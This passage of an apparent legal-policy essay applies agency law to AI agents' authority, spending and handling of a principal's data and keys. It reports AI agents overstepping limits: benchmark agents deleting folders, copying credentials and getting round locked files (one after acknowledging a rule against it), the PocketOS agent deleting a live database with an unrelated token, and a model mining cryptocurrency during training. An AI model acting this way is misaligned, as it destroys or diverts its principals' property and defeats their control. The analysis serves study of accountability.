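Other tests from 2026 help explain why the rate varies. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks with opportunities to do too much. One task was to tidy a folder that held two junk files, some project files and the only copy of a company's production credentials (the passwords and keys for its live systems). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything in the folder.

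Qu and colleagues prepared 76 of their scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had consented to. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the statement was included, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. For two other models, the rate was 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points higher without the statement. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it was only 2.6 points for GLM-4.6 in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request and the files in the folder.

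The harness mattered even more in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as a system that asks before continuing. Zhang and colleagues tested other models and found almost no difference, with a rate of 18.1% in OpenHands and 19.6% in Anthropic's harness. This may be because the two teams configured the software differently, or because the user in AuthorizationBench is always there to answer, so an agent that pauses can soon carry on. A buyer should not assume that a harness with a low rate in one test will have a low rate elsewhere.

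Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make the test harder to recognise. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had an AI model continue it by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. They steered the sessions towards three situations and tested three models in each, for 900 audits in all. Most runs involved little or no overreach, and the average score was about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. But the situation made an enormous difference:

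- When a colleague's access credentials lay in a nearby file and the agent's own had stopped working, agents used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of every 100 audits.
- When the user only asked questions, agents changed files anyway in 6 to 31.
- When the file they needed to edit was locked, agents tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94.

The last figure is weaker evidence of overreach than it looks, because a locked file can be a deliberate limit or a technical fault, and programmers often unlock files. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying to get round the lock entirely. Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 audits, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

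A written limit is cheap, and these results suggest that it is worth writing one, although some models will cross it anyway.

### What the tests leave out

The tasks in both large benchmarks are short. Zhang and colleagues gave agents five minutes and at most 35 turns, and Cao and colleagues kept each task to one session with one user. Neither team tested longer deployments, such as an agent running a firm's purchasing for three months. Such an agent has many more opportunities to exceed its authority, and may also treat having done so before as precedent.

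Neither team measured large acquisitions of money or computing power. AuthorizationBench includes finance and online shopping tasks and covers harms such as unauthorised purchases, but the money is simulated and the headline rate doesn't depend on the amount. Deleting a promotional email counts as one overstep, as would committing a firm to $20,000 of cloud computing. The rates therefore measure how often agents exceed their authority, but not by how much. They also provide little evidence of whether an agent favours someone other than its principal, which researchers have studied separately in negotiations.

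Both teams count only the actions they listed in advance, so an agent that did something unwelcome but unforeseen would pass. If AuthorizationBench included the survey firm's task but its list omitted vendor credits, an agent could keep the $60 without affecting its score.

Neither team gave the same tasks to people, although the legal standard is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood. If competent human assistants also overstepped in 15% of the AuthorizationBench tasks, many of its instructions would be unclear and the agents' 19.2% would look fairly ordinary, whereas a human rate of 2% would make the agents far worse than human assistants.

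### The PocketOS deletion

In Lim and Neo's audits, agents rarely used a colleague's credentials, though in some audits the agent never came across them. In *SNARE* (2026), a related test of overeager behaviour, four coding agents only had to move an old database to a new structure, but all four copied production credentials into other files. The best-documented real case is the loss of a database at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms.

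On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing changes. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting storage. The volume held the live database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

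Car rental firms had customers arriving the next morning and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway recovered the missing data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

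The agent had technical permission to delete the volume, because Railway's system accepted the token, but it did not have authority. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and a human contractor who found a token for managing domains could not reasonably conclude that the company wanted it used to erase storage. Crane's instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule covered only commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and the agent deleted the volume another way. But the rule was plainly meant to prevent destruction the user had not requested, and that purpose applies more strongly to a storage volume than to a few lines of code.

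When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but like a model's written reasoning, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. If the agent did guess this, it was also mistaken about what it was deleting, but the mistake would not have given it authority to use the token.

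Crane and Railway agree on these main facts but disagree about how far PocketOS could have protected itself. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token to certain operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. A token limited to staging would probably have saved the live database. However, such limits only control where a token works, and PocketOS needed one based on what the token was for.

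Railway treated the agent's request as it would any request from a script with a valid token. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident Railway extended the same delay to requests made by software.

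## Apparent authority: when a principal is bound by an agent's overreach

When PocketOS's coding agent asked Railway to delete a storage volume, Railway's system received a valid token but not Crane's instructions. Sellers and banks, too, usually see an order but not the instructions behind it. If the agent had no actual authority to place the order, the rule of apparent authority often makes the principal bear the cost.

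### A belief the principal caused

Under Section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The agent can then bind the principal even without actual authority, which depends on what the principal conveyed to the agent rather than to the third party.

Suppose a company makes an employee its purchasing manager, names her on its website and pays for her orders for two years. It has privately told her not to spend more than $1,000 without approval. She orders $3,000 of office chairs from a supplier that doesn't know about the limit. She has breached her duty to stay within her authority, but the company must still pay for the chairs because its own conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe she could buy them. If secret limits counted against outsiders,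 suppliers would have to check a buyer's instructions before every sale, and companies could use those limits to get out of deals they regretted.

The supplier's belief that the agent has authority must be reasonable, so the supplier could not hold the company to an order for a yacht. The belief must also come from something the principal did. If a stranger calls the supplier and claims to be buying for the company, the company owes nothing, however convincing the stranger was. Likewise, an AI agent cannot give itself apparent authority by assuring a new vendor that its user has approved the purchase.

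An agent's apparent authority can continue after its job ends. Under § 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. When the survey firm's AI agent delivers its analysis on Friday, the vendor doesn't hear that the job is over, so an order the agent places through the same account the following Tuesday could still bind the firm.

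An undisclosed principal is one whose existence the third party does not know of. Under the American Law Institute's § 2.06, such a principal also cannot rely on private limits on the agent's authority that a third party would not have expected if it had known about the principal.

Two related rules cover cases where the principal did nothing to suggest that the agent had authority. Estoppel, in § 2.05, applies when someone carelessly lets a third party believe in an agent's authority, or notices the belief and takes no reasonable steps to correct it, and the third party is harmed by justifiably acting on that belief. For example, an employee's AI agent, which the firm never approved, might order computing capacity in the firm's name. If the firm sees the confirmations and ignores them while the vendor turns other customers away to reserve the capacity, the firm may have to compensate the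 vendor.

Ratification can bind a principal after the event. Under § 4.01, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit summarises it, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act is treated as having authorised it. If the survey firm finds an unwanted subscription on its bill and then uses the service for its next three projects, it can't later disown the purchase.

### Why the principal has to set limits

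The purchasing manager's duty not to order the chairs comes from § 8.09, and it is the same whether or not the supplier can enforce the sale. Section 2.03, on apparent authority, imposes no duty on the agent and only determines who pays for her overreach. When the company has to pay, it has a reason to prevent further overreach.

A principal can try to recover the cost of an overreach from a human agent, who also has a job and a reputation to lose. An AI agent has no money and nothing comparable at stake, so the principal bears the cost unless a contract shifts it to the developer or deployer.

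The principal is usually well placed to prevent the loss. Suppose an AI agent makes an unwanted $2,400 commitment in one task out of every 100. That costs the firm an average of $24 per task, or $1,200 a year if it runs 50 tasks a year. Lowering the account's spending limit to $500 might take ten minutes. To provide the same protection, the vendor would have to question every customer about every order.

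However, the incentive works only on principals who know about the risk, and many consumers will first hear of the rule when they receive a bill. It also covers only harm that the principal bears through a contract. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list to someone's AI assistant had no contract to enforce against the assistant's user, so apparent authority gave that user no reason to be more careful.

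### The $2,400 plan

In the survey case's third event, the AI agent breaks the firm's $500 cap by signing the firm up for a $2,400 annual plan. Whether the firm must pay depends on what the vendor has seen. Treating the AI agent as a human agent again is the easiest way to find the answer.

In one version, the vendor sees only the firm's account. The firm opened that account, attached a means of payment and gave the agent access. A $2,400 plan is an ordinary business purchase, and the vendor has no reason to suspect a limit, so the firm will likely have to pay. Its $500 instruction, like the private limit on the purchasing manager, has no effect on the vendor. A much stranger order might turn out differently. If a firm that had never spent more than $200 a month suddenly ordered $200,000 of computing at three in the morning, a sensible vendor would check with the firm before accepting.

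In the other version, the firm shows the vendor the $500 limit before the order arrives. The vendor cannot then reasonably believe that the agent may buy a $2,400 plan, so it cannot hold the firm to the purchase unless the firm ratifies it. The vendor also has a reason to stop the order or ask the firm to confirm it.

A published limit has to be clear to do this. If the vendor bills the annual plan at $200 a month, it might read a bare "$500" as a limit on each payment and think the order is well within it. Somebody also has to receive the limit. If the vendor's software discards a figure entered in an order form, that figure is weaker evidence of notice than one a salesperson has acknowledged. But a vendor that automates its sales shouldn't gain much by ignoring what customers send it.

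Publishing the spending limit would not help with the earlier $240 subscription, because that order kept the total under $500 and the vendor would not know its purpose. To avoid being bound by it, the firm would have needed to tell the vendor that the agent was buying for a single analysis due on Friday. Few firms would think to do this, and most vendors would not want to judge whether each purchase suited the customer's project. Some might refuse to deal with agents that have complicated limits. Digital proof of what a principal has delegated could make such limits easier to check.

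### An airline and its chatbot

A court can reach a similar result without agency law. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada would not refund the difference.

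Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. This was negligent misrepresentation, a tort that does not depend on anyone's authority. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

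Calling the chatbot an agent would not have spared the airline liability, because principals are often liable for what their agents tell customers. In another case, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape a negligence claim, which requires carelessness, but that care would be no defence under apparent authority if the customer reasonably took the chatbot's offer to be the company's.

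*Moffatt* is a weak precedent because the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided it on written submissions, and Air Canada neither explained its main argument nor produced the contract terms it relied on. But the decision suggests that posting a limit on a website is not always enough to disclose it. The correct rule was one click away, and the tribunal still saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A firm that posts its AI agent's spending cap on a page that vendors never open probably has not effectively disclosed it to them.

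### Contracts that software makes

Legislatures have also dealt directly with contracts that no human reviews. The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 uses the term "electronic agent", but it applies whether or not the software is an agent in the Restatement's sense. Illinois's version, in the General Assembly's *Automated transaction*, lets the parties' electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also contract with a person. The survey firm therefore can't escape the $2,400 plan just because nobody looked at the order.

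The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers contracts that use AI and deals between machines. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not enough to undo the attribution. The drafters chose not to address the software's legal status. In its guide, UNCITRAL explains that it avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might imply that such systems have a will of their own.

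An optional provision, Article 8, comes close to the two versions of the $2,400 plan. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

When the vendor sees only the account, the second condition fails and Article 8 does not help the firm. When the vendor has seen the cap, the second condition is probably met, but the first may not be. Zhang and colleagues found that AI agents exceeded their instructions in about a fifth of test runs. A vendor could argue that a firm using such an agent in late 2026 should expect some overreach, even if it could not predict this particular purchase. The firm would reply that a general risk of overreach doesn't make a $2,400 plan foreseeable. If the vendor won, Article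 8 would protect the firm less than the apparent authority rule does, because the vendor's knowledge of the cap is enough to defeat apparent authority under § 2.03. Article 8 leaves other rules of law in place, so the firm might still avoid being bound on other grounds.

Businesses that regularly deal with each other can settle such points in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

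### Whether a tool needs apparent authority

Deborah DeMott and Eliza Mik, a contract law scholar, disagree about whether apparent authority is necessary if statutes already attribute software's actions to its user. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article in which DeMott argues that an AI agent is a tool and not a legal agent. DeMott nevertheless thinks apparent authority could supply "anchor points for liability" when a person presents a tool to outsiders as able to act for them. An outsider cannot see how a company instructed its software or whether the software is working properly, so the company should not be able to defend itself by saying it never programmed the tool to make a particular offer.

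Mik agrees with much of the article but has two objections to this part. First, if the software is a tool, its user is already liable for what it does, so the doctrine is redundant. Second, apparent authority assumes that the third party sees two entities, a principal and someone acting for it. Mik doubts that a shopper dealing with a bot on Amazon's site would distinguish the bot from Amazon, and reads *Moffatt* as indirect support. The problem is worse when the software works unseen in the background, or when the third party is another AI agent.

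Whether people perceive one party or two seems to depend on the setting. Mik's example is a company's bot on the company's own website, where most customers probably see only one party. An AI agent that emails a supplier, introduces itself as an assistant and names the firm it is buying for presents two quite clearly. Section 2.03 refers to "an agent or other actor", which leaves some room for DeMott's view, although the drafters presumably had people in mind.

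Mik's redundancy point is more convincing on whether the user is liable at all than on how far that liability goes. If everything the AI agent does is the firm's own act, the firm has in effect ordered the $2,400 plan, and a court would need another rule to stop a vendor that knew about the cap from profiting from the order. The law of mistake might provide one, as might Article 8 where a country has enacted it. Apparent authority already provides a test based on what the vendor could reasonably believe, given what the firm had shown it. So the doctrine could help courts decide when users should not have to pay, even if they don't need it to establish liability.

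### The user's permission and the platform's

A user who authorises an AI agent to shop for her may be bound by what it buys, but her authorisation does not oblige the shop to give the agent access. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been fighting over such access since November 2025.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not access the Amazon store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it identified itself to websites, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

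In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The three judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

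This treatment of the assistant fits Mik's view that the person using a tool is responsible for it, but the ruling is narrow because it concerned a temporary order and one word in an anti-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and whether a company with more control over its assistant might count as entering the site. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which still stands, the same court held a company liable under the same law because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed. A developer whose AI agent logs in from the developer's servers may therefore have a weaker defense than one whose agent works through the user's own browser.

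Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. That weekend Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate the Conditions of Use Amazon's customers have accepted.

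The appeals court had expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Frankfurt Kurnit says platforms have a legitimate interest in security and fraud prevention, but warns that letting them block AI agents could also protect their advertising business at the expense of customers' choice. Both concerns are real. Requiring agents to identify themselves would meet some of Amazon's objections, but it would not settle whether Amazon may block all of them.

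Contract terms also affect the user, who accepted Amazon's conditions and could lose her account if her AI agent breaks them. Her instruction to buy a kettle doesn't show that she would take that risk. If the agent encounters Amazon's notice halfway through the purchase, the notice is therefore relevant to its actual authority, and it should stop and ask her before looking for another way in.

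## The duty to keep and account for the principal's property

An agent who finishes a job usually still has some of the principal's property. On Friday, the survey firm's AI agent delivers its analysis but keeps an access key, a copy of the customer table and part of the $500. The rules on authority determine what the agent could buy and whether the firm must pay for it. Other agency rules cover how an agent must look after the principal's property, what it must record and what it must give back.

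### Separate, recorded and reported

DeMott sets out the three parts of Section 8.12. An agent may not handle the principal's property so that it looks like the agent's own. The agent also may not mix it with anyone else's property. Finally, the agent must keep accounts of the money and other property it receives or pays out for the principal, and show the principal those accounts.

An agent can break the first two rules without losing any of the principal's money. Suppose a letting agent pays tenants' rent into her personal bank account and forwards all of it on time. If she dies or goes bankrupt, her heirs or creditors will assume the balance was hers, and the landlord will have to prove which part is his.

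Section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's text bars an agent from using the principal's property "for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party", and from using or passing on confidential information for such purposes. Both duties continue after the job ends. DeMott cites a 2017 Australian case in which two senior employees of the company Lifeplan lined up business for a rival, then resigned and joined it, taking Lifeplan's customer lists. The duty of confidentiality also binds a subagent, someone the agent appoints to do part of the work, even if the subagent has signed nothing. By analogy, an AI agent that gives the survey firm's customer table to a second AI agent for cleaning should also pass on the limits on using and sharing it.

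Under § 8.11, as DeMott (2007) describes it in *Disloyal Agents*, the agent must also make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's work. One of her examples of disloyalty, in which the agent also withheld such a fact, comes from the memoir of Warren Seavey, who drafted the second Restatement. In 1926 Seavey bought a house for $500 more than the lowest price the seller had told her estate agent she would take, and the estate agent kept the difference. The seller received the price she expected, so she had no reason to ask for an account unless the estate agent told her what Seavey had offered.

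This duty covers the agent's own conduct. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), a Delaware court held that a chief executive may have breached it by not telling the board about changes to the pay package of her new second-in-command. But an agent need not report a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else, and a principal can say that it does not want certain kinds of information. An AI agent that works for two competitors could not justify revealing one's plans by citing its duty to the other.

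Reporting is especially important because the law generally treats a principal as knowing whatever its agent has learned that is material to the agent's duties. If a human buyer reads that a contract renews unless the customer cancels within 30 days, and doesn't tell her employer, the employer may be bound by the renewal. An agent cannot use this rule against its own principal. In *Zendejas v. Redman* (2016), a man had hired an agent to find a horse for his son. The agent hid the horse's history and the fact that he was also working for its owner. When the horse proved untrainable and the father sued, the agent argued that the law deemed the father to know everything the agent knew. The court rejected this argument because the rule exists to protect outsiders.

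### When an agent cannot explain a payment

English courts make the agent prove where the principal's money went. Otherwise, an agent could gain by keeping no records, which would weaken the duty to keep them.

In *Papiss Demba Cissé v Sandra Diene & Anor* (2025), the High Court in Manchester applied the rule. Cissé, a former Newcastle United footballer, let his agent, Madou Diene, run his finances. Diene had full access to Cissé's bank accounts, and he alone had some of the codes and passwords. Cissé did not use online banking or receive statements. When Cissé eventually asked for an explanation of the payments out of his accounts, Diene had kept no record of what they were for.

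Cissé's side listed more than 1,400 transactions in a spreadsheet, and the court ordered Diene to state who had received each payment, why, and whether Cissé had agreed to it. Diene wrote "no evidence" in the evidence column and usually only "oral instruction" in the consent columns. The judge had accepted earlier that some of the payments might well have been for Cissé's benefit. But when an agent fails to keep proper accounts, "everything is presumed against" that agent, so Diene had to show which payments had benefited Cissé. He could not, and the judge awarded Cissé £1,283,786.

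An AI agent's user is often in a position similar to Cissé's. The user gives the agent access, does not watch the transactions, and has less information about them than the agent or the company running it.

In an earlier case, *Equitas v Horace Holman* (2007), the Commercial Court in London dealt with a reinsurance broker suspected of holding on to its client's money. According to Murrin and Ludlam, lawyers at the firm that represented the client, the client first had to prove that the broker had received a sum, and the broker then had to prove that it had passed the sum on. The broker could prove this for only part of the money. The court also said that an agent's records must let the principal find out the true state of the account at any stage.

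The court rejected the broker's argument that its ledgers were its own working papers, because they recorded transactions the broker had carried out for the client. An agent also may not refuse to produce a client's records on the ground that it keeps them in the same system as other clients' records. Many deployers store the logs of all their customers' AI agents together, and on this reasoning they should be able to extract one customer's entries without exposing other customers' entries.

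An agent whose principal owes it money can't simply take the money from the funds it holds. In *Torix v. Allred*, an American case, a witness explained that the disputed proceeds would have gone towards Torix's feed bill. The court answered that an agent who has received money for the principal has a duty to deliver it. Agents often have a lien, which is a right to hold property until the principal pays them, but this isn't a right to spend it. A deployer should therefore not deduct an overdue fee from the budget a customer has given its AI agent, unless the customer has agreed.

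### Mixed money and what it buys

Courts are just as strict with an agent who mixes the principal's goods with his own. In *Yates v. Arden* (1838), a federal court in the District of Columbia held that such an agent must tell the goods apart, and that the principal gets everything if the agent can't. Georgia put a narrower version into its code in 1863. As Pocket Law's *Mingling Goods of Principal and Agent* reproduces it, the rule applies only to an agent who mixes the goods wilfully.

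Money is harder to trace, since nobody can say which pounds in a mixed bank account belong to whom. In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), a solicitor had sold a client's bonds, paid the proceeds into his own account and kept spending from it. The English Court of Appeal presumed that he had spent his own money first.

Suppose an agent has £300 in his account and adds £500 that belongs to his principal, which makes £800.

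- He spends £250 on a holiday. The law treats this as his own money, so £500 of the remaining £550 belongs to the principal.
- He spends £400 instead. His own £300 goes first, then £100 of the principal's. The principal can claim the whole remaining £400, and the agent personally owes the other £100.

As long as the agent pays in nothing more, then, the principal can claim either £500 or the whole balance, whichever is less.

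The presumption would help the agent if he bought something valuable first and then wasted the rest of the money. If he spent £300 on shares and then gambled away the remaining £500, he could say that he bought the shares with his own money. In *Re Oatway* (1903), an English court rejected this argument and allowed the claim against the shares.

Such a claim depends on tracing, which means following property into whatever the agent exchanged it for. *Veil v. Mitchel* (1821), a federal case from Pennsylvania, allowed a principal to follow goods into other property that the agent had bought with the proceeds, even after the agent became insolvent. The exception was where those handling the agent's affairs had already paid the property away without notice of the claim. The principal is also entitled to profits. Under *Yates*, if an agent speculates with $100 of the principal's money and turns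 it into $150, the principal is entitled to the full $150.

Tracing suits AI agents better than an ordinary debt claim because a debt is worth little if the debtor owns nothing, while tracing needs only an identifiable thing that the property has turned into. Tracing fails when nothing is left, which happens often with software. For example, an hour of rented computing is gone once the agent has used it.

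### Five kinds of resource

These rules were written with money and goods in mind. An AI agent also uses computing power, data and access keys, and it creates new things as it works. The table shows roughly how the rules would apply to these.

| Resource | During the task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay from an account in the principal's name and record the purpose of each payment | Return unspent money, refunds and credits |
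| Computing power | Label each rented machine with its owner and task, and run nothing else on it | Shut the machines down and report the hours used |
| Data | Keep it apart from other clients' data and record every copy | Hand over the results and delete the copies |
| Access keys | Use each key only for the purpose the principal issued it for, and do not copy it elsewhere | List the keys and any copies so that the principal can revoke them |
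| Things the agent makes | Create accounts, files and running processes in the principal's name | Hand over what the principal needs and close the rest |

Things the agent creates are the easiest to forget, because the principal never lent them and may not know that they exist. If the survey firm's AI agent leaves a machine running at 50 cents an hour, the firm will owe $360 after 30 days, twice the cost of the analysis. If the agent opens an account in the deployer's name, the firm's files in it will look like the deployer's property, and the firm may lose access to them when it changes deployers.

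An agent can easily copy keys without intending to misuse them. In the *SNARE* test, four coding agents copied production credentials into other files when they were only moving a database. A principal that later cancelled the agent's access would still have had live credentials in files it did not know about.

An agent can also divert computing power to an entirely different use, as one called ROME did while a team at Alibaba was training it. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred, and the team found that their timing matched episodes in the training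 records when the model was using tools and running code. Among other things, the model had used computing power meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks did not require it.

The team, as the principal, had supplied the computing power for one purpose, and the model used some of it for another. It is less clear whether that fits § 8.05 exactly, since the section refers to "the agent's own purposes or those of a third party". The ROME team calls the behaviour a side effect of using tools under this kind of training, which is hard to call a purpose, and does not say who would have received the coins. For software, it is easier to ask whether the use served the principal's purpose, and mining plainly did not. On the reasoning in *Yates*, any coins would have belonged to the team, though they would not have compensated it for the lost training time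 or the legal trouble it feared.

*Let It Flow* does not report how much computing power the model diverted, so the case shows that such diversion can happen but not how large the losses are. It also shows why a principal needs records from more than one source. The team's first warning came from the firewall, not from the training curves it was already watching.

### Closing the survey account

Some statutes already require a basic account from people who manage another person's affairs. The Florida Senate's text of the state's law on powers of attorney, for instance, makes an agent keep a record of all receipts, disbursements and transactions made for the principal. An AI agent's closing account would need to cover more than transactions:

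- the money it received, each payment with its purpose, and every refund or credit
- commitments that continue, such as a subscription and its renewal date
- the data it copied, where the copies are and who else has received them
- the keys it used and whether they still work
- the accounts, files and processes it created
- anything else the principal would want to know, including what went wrong

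The last item comes from § 8.11 and requires the agent to be somewhat selective in what it reports, since few users would find a subscription purchase in a 10,000-line log. An agent that stops halfway through a task should also report. DeMott writes that a human agent who abandons a principal without notice breaches the duty of loyalty, partly because the principal may miss a deadline it thinks the agent is handling.

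In the survey case, leaving out the variant with the $2,400 plan, the money comes to this:

| Item | Amount | Due to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the firm | $500 | |
| Computing for the analysis | $180 | $0 |
| Twelve-month subscription, unauthorised | $240 | $240 |
| Unspent | $80 | $80 |
| Credit from the vendor | $60 | $60 |
| **Total due** | | **$380** |

Subtracting the $180 properly spent from the $500 and adding the $60 credit gives the same total. The AI agent owes the firm the credit because an agent may not keep a reward from a third party for how it handled the principal's business. If the vendor applied the credit to the firm's own account, the firm already has it, and the AI agent only needs to report it.

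The $240 owed for the subscription could fall. If the vendor cancels the subscription and refunds $200, the firm is still owed $40 for it. If the firm decides to keep the subscription, it ratifies the purchase and is owed only $140 in all. But the firm can ratify the purchase only if it knows the material facts. An account that lists "cloud services, $420" would hide the subscription, so approving that line would not ratify the purchase.

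The firm should also say so when it disagrees with the agent's account. DeMott notes that if a principal learns of an agent's excesses and does not object, the agent may reasonably conclude that its authority has grown. If the AI agent keeps notes from one job to the next, and the firm sees the $240 and says nothing, the agent will have some reason next quarter to think that the firm likes it to plan ahead.

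Two items, the AI agent's copy of the customer table and the access key, have no dollar value. The agent must delete its copy of the table, and the firm must revoke the key. The firm can do this without the agent, and revoking the key disables every copy of it. Keys that expire automatically would make this step unnecessary.

### Who pays the $240

The firm can recover $140 of the $380 fairly easily, because $80 never left its account and $60 is a credit that somebody can transfer. The other $240 has gone to the vendor.

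A human agent would owe the firm that sum, but an AI agent has nothing to pay it with. Tracing gives the firm a claim to what the $240 bought, but that is a subscription already in its name that it doesn't want. The vendor had no reason to doubt the order, so it can probably keep the payment. The firm therefore bears the loss unless the vendor offers refunds or the deployer has agreed to cover such purchases.

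The presumption against an agent without records could still be useful here if a contract applied it to the company that keeps the records. A deployer that runs the AI agent and holds its logs is in much the same position as Diene was, because it has better access to the facts than the customer. The deployer's terms could treat any payment it can't explain as unauthorised and require it to repay the customer. That would give the deployer a strong reason to keep good logs. Such a term would make no sense for a firm that runs the AI agent on its own machines, since the firm would hold the logs itself.

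Such a clause would not recover the $240. Even a perfect record, showing that the AI agent bought a subscription on a known date because it might be useful later, would show only that the firm had lost the money. Someone with money would still have to agree, or be forced, to repay it.

### Data that cannot go back

An agent that returns $80 no longer has the money, but it can return the customer table and still have a copy. For data, the nearest equivalent to returning money is deleting every copy, and the firm can't check this as it can check a bank balance. After the AI agent removes the table from its working folder, copies may remain in a backup, in a log of its conversation with the model, or with a vendor whose tool it used. An honest closing account would list the remaining copies and when they will expire.

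The rule on mixed goods also works badly for data. If a deployer merges the firm's 2,000 customer records with 3,000 from another client and cannot separate them, *Yates*, applied literally, would give the firm all 5,000. That is fair when a careless agent loses his own goods, but here it would give 3,000 people's details to a company they have never dealt with. No later remedy works well, so the deployer has to keep the records apart from the start.

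A model may also retain what it has read, and how serious that is depends on where the information is kept. The model loses access to its working context, which holds the current conversation, when the session ends. Notes the AI agent saves for later jobs last longer, but someone can find and delete them. If a developer uses the session to train a model, parts of the customer table may end up in that model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. That data is difficult to remove reliably without retraining the model without it.

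The law lets human agents remember a principal's confidential information but forbids them to use or disclose it, and relies on their ability to keep it to themselves. A model trained on a table of customer records might reproduce a customer's address if a stranger asks the right question. For AI agents, the duty in § 8.05 therefore has to start earlier, with a rule against training on a principal's confidential data unless the principal consents.

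### Accounts that the agent writes itself

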